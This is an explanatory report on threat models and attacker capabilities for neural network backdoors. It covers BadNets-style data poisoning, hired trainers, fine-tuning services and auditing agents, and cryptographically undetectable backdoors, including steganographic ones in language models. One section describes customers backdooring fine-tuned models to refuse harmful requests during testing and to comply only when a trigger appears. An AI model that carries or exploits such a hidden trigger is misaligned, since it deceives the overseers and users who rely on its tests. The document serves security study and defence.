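# Threat models and attacker capabilities for neural network backdoors

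## What is a backdoor, and what does a threat model for one have to say?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that somebody planted there on purpose. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a feature the attacker chose beforehand (the trigger), it does something else that the attacker chose (the payload). Many papers call this a trojan. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, trace the idea back to 2013 and the rush of research on it to 2017, the year of the image-recognition attack BadNets. By 2019 the US Army Research Office and the intelligence research agency IARPA were running a programme, TrojAI, to develop ways of detecting backdoors.

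The risk from a backdoor depends largely on who could plant one. A company that trains a model for a customer has more control over it than a stranger who can only add a few doctored photographs to the training data. Security researchers write down their assumptions about an attack in a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, control, knowledge and resources, and what the defender can still check.

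A traffic-sign classifier receives a photograph from a car's camera and returns one of about forty labels, such as "stop" or "80 km/h". An attacker might want it to label every sign correctly except stop signs with a small yellow sticker, which it should label "80 km/h".

### How a model is made, and where someone could interfere

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers, called weights, that a program sets during training. The developer first collects data, here photographs of signs, each with its correct label. Developers assemble the training code mostly from public software libraries. The code runs a batch of photographs through the network, compares the answers with the labels and computes the loss, a single number that is large when the answers are bad. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps many thousands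 of times. The result is a file of weights. The developer tests the network on photographs kept out of training, then installs it in cars or releases it as a checkpoint, a saved set of weights that other people can download.

Many models go through another round of training after release. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes the usual chain, in which an author publishes a model, another organisation downloads it, trains it further on private data and puts the result online, and end users send it queries. Some published models also come with program code that the downloader has to run to load the model. After pretraining a language model on general text, developers add stages of training on examples of instructions and on people's preferences between answers. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language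 Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists both of these kinds of data as entry points for backdoors, along with adapters, which are small add-on sets of weights.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, identifies three basic ways to insert a backdoor: poison the data, alter the code, or change the weights directly. For the sign classifier, an outsider could upload doctored photographs to a site from which the developer gathers images. A contributor to a public software library could alter the lines that compute the loss. An employee with access to the training server might be able to do either, and also edit the finished model file. Attacks can also happen after the model is deployed. Gao and colleagues describe some that flip individual bits of a model's weights in the memory of a shared server. They cover attacks at every stage except testing, when the attacker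 wants the backdoor to stay inactive.

### The two requirements

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, write the definition of a backdoor as a pair of probabilities. Let $x$ be a photograph and $y$ its correct label, and let $\mathcal{D}$ stand for the mix of photographs that the classifier ordinarily meets. The backdoored classifier $\tilde f$ must stay accurate on clean inputs:

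$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\tilde f(x)\neq y\big]\;\le\;\epsilon + c$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an upper limit on the error rate of a well-trained honest classifier, and $c$ is a small additional loss of accuracy that the attacker hopes nobody will notice. Now write $A(x)$ for the same photograph with the trigger added, and $y_t$ for the label the attacker wants. The classifier must also give that label on nearly all triggered inputs:

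$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\tilde f(A(x)) = y_t\big]\;\ge\;1-\epsilon_{\text{atk}}, \qquad y\neq y_t$$

The condition $y \neq y_t$ excludes photographs that actually show an 80 km/h sign, because the correct answer for them is also the one the attacker wants.

Experimenters estimate these probabilities with two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the model handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which it produces the output the attacker wants. Suppose a backdoored sign classifier gets 96.8% of 10,000 test photographs right, compared with 97.0% for a classifier without a backdoor, and classifies 990 out of 1,000 stickered stop signs as "80 km/h". Its clean accuracy is 96.8% and its attack success rate is 99%.

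How small $c$ has to be is a matter of judgement. Choudhary and colleagues' attack lowers accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. A user with a clean copy of the same model would notice a drop of eight points, but someone who downloads a model from a stranger usually has no such copy. A high success rate is not strictly necessary either, since an attacker who can put stickers on fifty stop signs may be content if one of them works. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026), a paper on attacks with a deliberately reduced success rate, notes that the well-known families of attack all try to maximise it, but this is a research convention more than something attackers need.

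To get both behaviours into one set of weights, an attacker who controls the loss can train for both at once. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, treat the model as learning two tasks, the main one and the backdoor one, and add up the losses. In the notation above, with $L$ for the function that compares an answer with a label:

$$\ell \;=\; \alpha_0\, L\big(\tilde f(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\alpha_1\, L\big(\tilde f(A(x)),\,y_t\big)$$

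The weights $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ set the balance between the main task and the backdoor task. The tasks conflict because the correct output for a stop sign with a sticker on it is "stop" in the main task and "80 km/h" in the backdoor task. If the weights are badly chosen, the model fails to learn one of the tasks.

An attacker who only supplies data can create the same objective without changing the loss function. In *Backdoor Learning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) calculate the relative weight of the backdoor term in this case as the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. If 500 of 50,000 training photographs show a stickered stop sign labelled "80 km/h", the weight is 500/49,500, or about 0.01. The developer's code averages the loss over all 50,000 photographs, so it minimises the attacker's objective along with the legitimate one. The poison budget is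 the number of poisoned examples, here 500, and the poisoning rate is their share of the whole training set, here 1%.

A backdoor's payload can be a different task, not just a wrong label. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov backdoored a model that counts the faces in a photograph so that it recognises particular people when the trigger is present.

The two probability conditions describe only how a model behaves, so a model could meet them by accident. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) hypothesizes that models trained normally on clean data commonly contain such weaknesses, which it calls natural backdoors. An attacker who finds one can exploit it, but nobody planted it, so the question of who had access to the data or the code does not arise.

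### Why an accuracy test misses it

A customer who tests the sign classifier on 10,000 ordinary photographs measures its clean accuracy, which the attacker took care to preserve. None of the photographs has the yellow sticker, so none activates the backdoor.

Testing on more photographs does little to reveal a backdoor. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding any failure in a system that fails once in a billion cases. A sticker of a particular colour in a particular place may well be rarer than one in a billion in ordinary traffic.

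A good accuracy score is no evidence against a backdoor. A tester who knew the trigger could expose the backdoor in a minute with one sticker and one stop sign, but guessing the trigger is much harder. A patch of ten by ten pixels, each either black or white, already allows about $10^{30}$ patterns, before counting variations in colour, position or shape. Defenders have better methods than guessing, some of which work backwards from the model to a likely trigger, but these are separate from accuracy testing and rely on their own assumptions.

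### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

Backdoors resemble an older problem, adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that an unmodified model gets them wrong. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers evaded a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs. Those stickers exploited weaknesses that the classifier already had, whereas a backdoor attacker picks whatever sticker is convenient and arranges for the model to respond to it.

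Backdoors are hardest to distinguish from adversarial examples in the case of universal adversarial patches, single patterns that fool an unmodified model on many different inputs. Gao and colleagues say that such a patch may be viewed as a "ghost" backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that a backdoor triggered by a pixel pattern achieves the same effect as a patch, but under worse conditions for the attacker, who has to tamper with the model as well as the input. Tampering with the model does give the attacker more choice of trigger. They planted a backdoor with a single-pixel trigger in models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, whereas the form of an adversarial patch depends on the model's existing weaknesses. Gao and colleagues add that triggers usually succeed much more often than patches, especially when the attacker wants one specific wrong answer.

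The other related attack is poisoning meant to make a model less accurate overall. A competitor might slip thousands of mislabelled signs into the training data so that the classifier gets only 70% right. NIST notes that the usual performance measures tend to expose such attacks because the damage is so broad. In this case, the developer sees the 70% and does not ship the product. A backdoor attacker may also poison the training data, but needs the model's accuracy to hold up.

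### What a threat model has to state

Carlini and colleagues describe a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They insist on one because, without it, claims for a defence are often either impossible or trivial to refute. They were writing about adversarial examples, where the attacker acts once, on the input. A backdoor must first be planted and then activated, which may happen years later.

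*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, one for planting it and one for activating it. The first, Backdoor, trains a classifier and also returns a secret key. The second, Activate, takes an ordinary input and the key and returns a slightly altered input that flips the classifier's answer. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants the backdoor, then sells a service to applicants who had no part in planting it, telling them which digits of the requested amount to change so that the bank's model approves their loans.

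The attacker's goal includes the payload and its scope. The payload may be a specific error, such as classifying stop signs as "80 km/h", or any error. The scope is the set of inputs on which the trigger works, which may be only stop signs or every sign.

NIST distinguishes between an attacker's control over the training data, its labels, the model, the source code and the inputs at the time of use, as well as the ability to query the model. Control over labels matters separately because an attacker who can submit photographs but leaves the labelling to the developer must use clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example carries a label that looks correct. NIST reports that this typically takes more poisoned examples than attacks that also control the labels.

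An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data and the model's design, to black-box, where the attacker knows almost nothing. These terms can mislead, because Goldwasser and colleagues use them to describe what the defender may inspect. Carlini and colleagues say that a defender should always assume the attacker knows how the defence works. The attacker's budget is separate from knowledge and control, and includes the number of examples the attacker can poison, as well as money, computing power and time.

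A threat model should also specify what access the attacker needs when the model is in use, which is easy to overlook. If the trigger is the yellow sticker, somebody has to attach it to a stop sign, at some risk of being seen, but that person decides which junction is affected and when. If the trigger is a line of snow along the top edge of the sign, the weather activates the backdoor and nobody has to visit the sign, but the attacker cannot choose where or when this happens. A natural trigger also has to be uncommon, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out, or the backdoor would noticeably reduce the model's ordinary accuracy. If 5 of 10,000 test photographs show snow-topped stop signs, misreading all of them lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points, which hardly anyone would notice.

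Some standard accounts leave out the snow case because they assume the attacker has some control over inputs when the model is used. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats limited access to these inputs as part of what distinguishes backdoor attacks, and NIST writes that the attacks require control of both training and test data. This requirement holds for stickers but is too strong as a general rule. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a backdoor that makes a model rate any review containing a certain name as positive, whoever wrote the review. Even when the attacker must deliver the trigger, the access needed can be modest. In the scenario of *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), a firm processes its correspondence with a backdoored language model, and the attacker activates the backdoor by emailing the firm.

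A threat model also has to specify what the defender controls, which Li and colleagues tabulate for different situations. A developer who uses a poisoned dataset can clean the data, change the training procedure and alter the resulting model. A customer who hands the training to an outside platform can alter only the model that comes back, for instance by training it a little further on a small trusted dataset. Someone who merely queries a model on another company's servers cannot alter it and can only screen its inputs.

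Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study input screening as a game in which the defender receives one input and has to say whether it activates a backdoor. The attacker's modified model may differ from the original on only a tiny fraction of ordinary inputs, but must differ on the trigger. The game assumes that the trigger is chosen at random, and the attacker's method has to work for whichever one comes up. If attackers could choose their own triggers, as real attackers presumably would, planting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy for the game to be interesting.

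So an attack success rate means little by itself. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models at all. A 99% rate for an attacker who ran the entire training process and a 60% rate for one who contributed a few hundred photographs are answers to different questions. Five kinds of attacker, each with a different place in the pipeline, come up again and again:

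- A company hired to train a model receives the customer's specification, and often the data, and runs the whole training process out of the customer's sight.
- A supplier of training data controls some of the examples and has no hand in the training itself.
- The publisher of a pretrained model shapes every weight in the checkpoint but cannot control what downloaders do to it afterwards.
- Someone who alters the training code can change how the loss is computed without ever seeing the data or the finished model.
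- An insider at an AI company has legitimate access to some combination of its data, code, weights and infrastructure, and may know which checks the company runs.

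## What can a company hired to train a model do?

A company hired to train a model controls every step between the customer's data and the finished weights. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described this arrangement as a threat model and carried out attacks under it. It focused on machine learning as a service, in which a cloud company trains models for a fee. Training an image network could take weeks on many graphics processors (GPUs), and few businesses owned enough of them. Demand for rented GPUs was so high that, two days before the 2017 deadline of a leading research conference, the price of an Amazon machine with 16 GPUs reached its maximum of $144 an hour.

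At the time, Google let customers upload a model and data and trained the model for them, while Amazon rented out a virtual machine with the software already installed. The threat model fits Google's service better because its customers handed over the training itself.

### The acceptance test

Gu and colleagues set out the exchange between customer and trainer roughly as follows:

1. The customer sends the trainer a set of training data and a description of the network, including the number and size of its layers.
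2. The trainer returns a complete set of weights.
3. The customer measures the model's accuracy on a validation set, a collection of labelled examples that the trainer has never seen.
4. The customer accepts the model if its accuracy reaches a threshold $a^*$, and otherwise rejects it.

With $\tilde f$ for the returned model and $\mathcal{A}$ for accuracy, the condition for acceptance is

$$\mathcal{A}\big(\tilde f,\,D_{\text{valid}}\big)\;\ge\;a^*$$

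The threshold may come from the customer's knowledge of the task, from a contract, or from a simpler model the customer trained in-house. The customer can't learn from any of these how accurate an honestly trained version of the same network would have been. Suppose the customer's in-house sign classifier gets 92% of signs right, the contract requires 95%, and an honest trainer would have delivered 97%. A backdoored model that scores 95.1% still passes, so the trainer can give up almost two percentage points of accuracy to the backdoor.

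Hiding the validation set from the trainer does not help the customer much, because the trainer can hold back some of the training data and measure the model's accuracy on it before delivery. If the held-back data and the validation set show the same kinds of signs, the two scores will be close.

The trainer wants the model to pass the test and the trigger to work. Gu and colleagues count the trigger as working when the model's answer differs from an honestly trained model's, whether or not the attacker chose the particular error.

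To reach these goals, the trainer may add examples with any labels and change settings such as the batch size or the learning rate, which controls how far each training step shifts the weights. The trainer may also write weights into the file by hand. The only thing the trainer can't change is the architecture, because the customer specified it. This rules out the simplest design, in which a second network detects the trigger and a final layer substitutes the attacker's answer. Instead, the trainer has to find weights that make the customer's own network perform its normal task and also give the attacker's answer when the trigger appears.

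### Digits and traffic signs

Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Their small network had two convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, and two more layers that turn those patterns into an answer. Without a backdoor, it classified 99.5% of digits correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. The researchers copied a random selection of training images, added the trigger to the copies, relabelled them and retrained the network.

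BadNets tested all 90 ways of making a network read one digit as another. With the single-pixel trigger, the error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. A more ambitious attack made the network read each triggered digit as the next one up. It failed on 0.56% of triggered images, and the error rate on clean images was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of a network trained without the backdoor.

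In some of these runs, training did not converge until the experimenters changed the step size and batch size, which a hired trainer can do but someone who only supplies data cannot. The attack still worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set. A hired trainer can use that many because the customer never sees the altered training set.

BadNets also includes a more realistic test, using Faster R-CNN, then a leading network for finding and classifying objects in photographs, and 8,612 images of American road signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The trigger was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. BadNets trained a separate network for each trigger to classify stop signs with that trigger as speed-limit signs.

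| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy doesn't show all of the damage. In the network backdoored with the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, which a customer might have noticed by breaking the results down by class. The network with the flower trigger would have been harder to detect, because its average accuracy was higher than that of the network without a backdoor.

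The experimenters also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. They tested only one photograph of it, which the network labelled a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. For the training images, they had pasted the trigger in digitally, scaling it to the size of the sign but not adjusting it for the sign's angle.

Another network learned to give a random wrong label to any sign with a yellow square sticker. Its accuracy on these signs was 1.3%, compared with 82.0% for a network without the backdoor, so little of the error came from the sticker covering part of the sign. The backdoor reduced accuracy on signs without the sticker by 3.6 points, to 86.4%.

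### From American to Swedish signs

The last experiment tested whether a backdoor survives when somebody retrains the network for a different task, as people often do with downloaded models. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained it on clean photographs of Swedish signs in five categories. As was common at the time, they kept the convolutional layers unchanged and retrained only the layers after them.

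The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a comparison network derived from an American one without a backdoor. On signs with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the comparison network's was 70.2%. The backdoor had survived in a weakened form, causing more mistakes but no longer producing an answer the attacker had chosen.

They then strengthened the attack by hand, using three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the American network that were active only when the trigger was present. They multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20 and repeated the retraining. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs dropped to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honestly trained network's score on such signs. The paper's headline figure, an average drop of 25%, comes from this strengthened attack. Accuracy on clean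 signs also fell, to 68.3%. A customer who required 70% accuracy on clean signs would have accepted the original backdoored network and rejected the strengthened one. With the weights multiplied by 100, accuracy fell to 30.8% on triggered signs and 59.4% on clean ones.

The networks in these experiments were small by today's standards, and even the sign detector without a backdoor got one sign in ten wrong. The attacks also relied mostly on poisoned data, which a weaker attacker might have been able to supply. Only adjusting the settings and editing the weights by hand required a hired trainer's access.

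### A strong attacker and a weak defender

Gao and colleagues' survey rates the success of attacks through outsourced training as "very high", and of attacks through pretrained models or collected data as "medium". These ratings are overall judgements about many separate experiments, not measurements under equal conditions. Still, there are good reasons to expect a hired trainer to succeed more often than the other attackers.

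A trainer can measure clean accuracy and attack success during training, and adjust the mix of clean and poisoned examples until both are high. Someone who only supplies data has to choose the poisoned examples in advance and hope they work with the developer's settings. The trainer also doesn't need to disguise the examples, so the trigger can be large and obvious. This helps with attacks in the physical world because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a trigger too faint for people to see is unlikely to keep working when the angle, distance and light change. A trainer who knows which defences the customer might use can also add a loss term that trains the model to evade them.

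Full control also allows payloads that unfold over time. Gao and colleagues describe an attack on a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards to make a sequence of decisions. The trigger appeared only briefly, but the harmful actions could begin several steps later and continue after it had gone, which would make it hard for an investigator to connect the two. In another case, a particular combination of the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles triggered a controller for autonomous cars to accelerate or brake to cause a crash or a traffic jam.

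The customer usually outsourced training for lack of expertise or computing power, and defending against a backdoor takes both. One method that Gao and colleagues review reconstructs a likely trigger from the model. It can take several days on some models, and it needs other, honestly trained models for comparison, which a customer who outsources training may be unable to produce. The customer also can't find the poisoned examples by inspecting its own data, because they exist only on the trainer's machines. Even a skilled customer may fail, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can't be detected by any efficient test.

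### Outsourced training in 2025 and 2026

Customers today often outsource only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on their own examples. *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for developers, describes one such service. The customer chooses an OpenAI model, sets aside some examples for testing, and uploads a file of at least ten others. Training takes minutes or hours, and the customer then receives an identifier to use when querying the new model.

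This customer has less control than the one in *BadNets*. The provider designed the architecture and trained the original model, so a dishonest provider could have planted a backdoor before the customer's data arrived. The customer can still run an acceptance test on the model, but cannot inspect its internals without a copy of the weights, which this customer does not have.

OpenAI is closing this service. OpenAI says organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Microsoft was still expanding its own service in April 2026, when it announced that customers in more than a dozen of its cloud regions could train OpenAI's o4-mini at lower prices (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's *Fine-tuning overview* describes a "serverless" option, in which Microsoft runs everything, and a "managed compute" option,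 in which customers provide their own virtual machines and have more control over the training. It recommends the serverless option for most customers, partly because many lack the allowance of computing power that managed compute requires.

Thinking Machines Lab's *What is Tinker?* describes a service that divides the work differently. The customer writes the loss function and the training loop, and the provider runs the heavy calculations on its own machines. The customer can download the resulting weights. The company promises to run "the exact computation you specified", and the customer has to trust it to do so. In principle, the customer could check this by repeating a few steps elsewhere and comparing the results, but that requires some of the hardware the service was meant to replace.

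Companies can also hire an AI developer as a contractor. Mistral AI's *Custom model training* advertises more than 100 custom models in production and lists uses in finance, healthcare, manufacturing and the public sector. In March 2026, Mistral launched Forge, a platform for training such models. VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models* reports that some clients train on their own machines and can pay for Mistral's researchers to work alongside their staff. An outside trainer may therefore still have access even when the client keeps the hardware in-house. eWeek's *Mistral Forge Gives Enterprises a New Way to Build Custom AI Models* cites analysts who expected few companies to adopt the platform in the near term.

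Forge's engineers also help clients clean their data and build their evaluations, according to *Mistral debuts Forge to bridge enterprise AI data gap*. This breaks the 2017 protocol's assumption that the trainer never sees the validation set. A dishonest contractor who knew the test questions could train the model to do well on them, hiding a larger loss of accuracy elsewhere.

### When the customer is the attacker

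In a fine-tuning service, the customer may be the attacker and the provider the victim. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this as one of four kinds of attacker access, in which the customer can only upload data and observe the resulting model's outputs. The provider has trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, and the customer wants a version that complies. A backdoor can help hide the change from the provider, because the model refuses such requests during testing and complies only when the trigger is present.

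Providers therefore run their own acceptance tests. According to *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, Microsoft checks the customer's data for harmful content before training, then tests the finished model in simulated conversations. OpenAI tests fine-tuned models in 13 categories, such as threats and instructions for self-harm, and blocks a model that fails too often in any of them. As in *BadNets*, a backdoored model can pass these tests if they don't include the trigger.

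Unlike the customer of 2017, the provider can read the training data, which is a large advantage. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, studied how much this helps. They fine-tuned several of OpenAI's models through its fine-tuning service, using eight attacks from earlier research, one of which had a backdoor trigger, and five harmless datasets. All eight attacks got past the existing checks. An AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then audited each fine-tuned model 20 times and gave it a risk score.

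An auditing agent with a full set of tools detected 56.2% of the attacks. These tools let it find a suspected trigger in the training data and then test the model with it. The agent detected 23.1% when it could only read the training data, and 1.4% when it could only query the original and fine-tuned models. The detection threshold was set so that 1% of audits of harmless models raised an alarm.

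That last figure is fragile, because 1% here means one false alarm in 100 audits. When no false alarms were allowed, the same agent detected only 6.2% of attacks. A version with fewer tools, which could read the data, query the models and run safety tests with the suspected trigger, detected 45.3% under the same rule.

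## Can the customer check a model that someone else trained?

The auditing agents did best when they could read the training data, but a customer who outsources training may have only the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test, including tests not yet invented. The proof holds if certain well-studied cryptographic problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, and the range of models it covers depends on whether the tester can see the weights.

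### What counts as undetectable

The definition compares two ways of producing a model: the honest training procedure that the customer asked for, which yields a classifier $f$, and the trainer's dishonest one, which yields $\tilde f$. A tester $A$ is any efficient algorithm that examines a classifier and outputs 1 to flag a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if every such tester satisfies

$$\Big|\Pr\big[A(f)=1\big]-\Pr\big[A(\tilde f)=1\big]\Big|\;\le\;\mathrm{negl}(n)$$

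Here $n$ is a security parameter, such as the length of a secret key, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power of $1/n$. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. A tester that flags 3% of honest models will also flag 3% of backdoored ones, give or take a negligible amount, so its alarms don't help the customer tell the two apart.

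A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it can't be detected by testers who can only send the model inputs and look at its outputs, such as a company that fine-tunes a model through OpenAI's service. It is white-box undetectable if it can't be detected even by testers who have the architecture and every weight, such as someone who downloads a checkpoint. The white-box guarantee is strictly stronger, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out, because a tester with the weights can also run every black-box test.

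### A trigger that nobody else can forge

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple design. The trainer divides the numbers that make up an input into $n$ groups and picks a secret string of $n$ bits, one for each group. The network checks whether the count of non-negative numbers in each group is odd or even and compares the result with that group's secret bit. If all $n$ groups match, the network gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise, it gives the normal one. With 100 groups, an ordinary input has about a 1 in $10^{30}$ chance of matching, but the attacker can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. However, anyone who reads the weights can find the secret string, and anyone who collects enough triggered inputs can work it out.

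Their main black-box construction replaces this check with a digital signature. The holder of a secret signing key can sign any message, and anyone with the public verification key can confirm that the signature is valid. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message, even given many genuine ones. The trainer builds the verification step into the network, alongside the original classifier. The network treats one part of the input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and gives the attacker's answer only if the signature is valid.

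In the loan example, the applicant's income, address and requested amount would form the message, and the low-order digits of some fields would carry the signature. The application form needs enough spare digits to hold the signature. To expose the backdoor by submitting test applications, the bank would have to forge a valid signature.

This construction works for any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The construction also gives the trainer what Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability, meaning that an applicant who buys even a hundred doctored applications learns nothing that helps to doctor another.

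A bank that has the weights may notice a signature checker inside its loan model, but it still can't find an input that activates the backdoor. Fine-tuning the model may not remove it. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network as three copies of itself that decide the answer by majority vote. A small change to any one weight can alter at most one vote, so the answer stays the same. The gradient, which training uses to adjust the weights, is therefore zero everywhere, and fine-tuning changes nothing. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would presumably be suspicious when the weights didn't change.

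*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classifiers. Its main drawback was the extra computation needed to check signatures, though the amount depends heavily on the signature scheme.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

The white-box result covers a much narrower class of models, built with a method called random Fourier features. Such a network has one hidden layer, and its classifier has the form

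$$f(x)=\operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\cos\!\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

The trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ at random, and training sets only the output weights $w_i$. The sign of the sum determines the decision, such as whether to approve a loan.

A dishonest trainer follows this procedure exactly, on the customer's own data, except that the trainer draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden periodic pattern along a secret direction. Adding a secret vector to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, $\cos(2\pi\cdot 0.1)$ is about 0.81, and $\cos(2\pi\cdot 0.6)$ is about −0.81. The sum therefore changes sign too, and a refusal becomes an approval.

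To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish these numbers from ordinary Gaussian (bell-curve) random numbers, a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. It is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on such lattice problems. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed a new quantum attack on some of them. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack exploits the extra algebraic structure of certain lattices, and Anthropic found no improved attack on unstructured ones. The backdoor result relies on arbitrary lattices, so it still stands.

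Goldwasser and colleagues give a second white-box construction, for networks with one random layer of ReLUs, units that output zero for any negative input. It relies on the difficulty of Sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that random data vary slightly more along one secret direction that involves only a few variables.

Developers normally train all of a network's layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that the backdoors would survive that, so these constructions cover almost none of the networks in use today. The random-features backdoor is also easy to copy. The attacker adds the same secret vector to every input, so anyone who sees one application before and after doctoring can subtract one from the other to get the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more serious problem, which it credits to Miranda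 Christ and Sam Gunn: someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the ones the key provides. By this measure the backdoor gives the trainer no special power, although it is still undetectable.

### What this means for certificates of robustness

Some customers want a guarantee that no small change to an input can alter the model's answer. An ideal training algorithm would always produce models with this property. If a dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in such a model, every input will have a close neighbour with the opposite answer. Any efficient test that certifies the honest models will also certify the backdoored one, because no efficient test can distinguish them.

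The signature construction defeats every certificate that relies only on queries, whatever the training algorithm. In random-features models, a backdoor can also evade tests that read the weights, even if the trainer uses a method designed to make the output weights certifiably robust. A customer could still get a robust model by modifying the one the trainer delivers, because a certificate for the modified model does not depend on whether the original was trained honestly.

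### Extensions to larger models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to any neural network that the trainer obfuscates before delivery. Obfuscation rewrites a program to hide its workings without changing its behavior, and a company might do this to protect trade secrets. The backdoor is also non-replicable. The paper adapts it to language models using steganography, which hides messages in innocent-looking text, because text has no low-order digits for an attacker to adjust.

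They call their constructions purely theoretical. The obfuscation they need is far too slow for real networks, and the proof compares the backdoored model with an honest model that is also obfuscated. A customer can avoid the problem by insisting on a readable network. Christiano and colleagues reached a related conclusion in their input-screening game, where no efficient defence is possible for function classes rich enough to support obfuscation.

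Three papers from 2026 come closer to ordinary networks. Choudhary and colleagues take a trained image classifier, add a faint signal to some of the weights in its last layers, and hide the signal with random noise. Detecting it is at least as hard as Sparse PCA. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the architecture. Three published detection methods did little better than guessing across nine combinations of architecture and dataset.

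The proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has had the same noise added. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training would not produce the noisy clean model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the noisy clean model gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector should not reject it. That is reasonable for a detector meant only to find backdoors. But a cautious customer could reject any model with unexplained noise in its weights, and the theorem does not rule out a test for such noise.

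Eggen and colleagues create a backdoor by amplifying a direction the network has already learned, the direction in its internal activations that best separates the attacker's two chosen classes. They tried five defences, including pruning and adding noise to the weights, and none disabled the backdoor without making the model unusable. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no practical test can detect the change.

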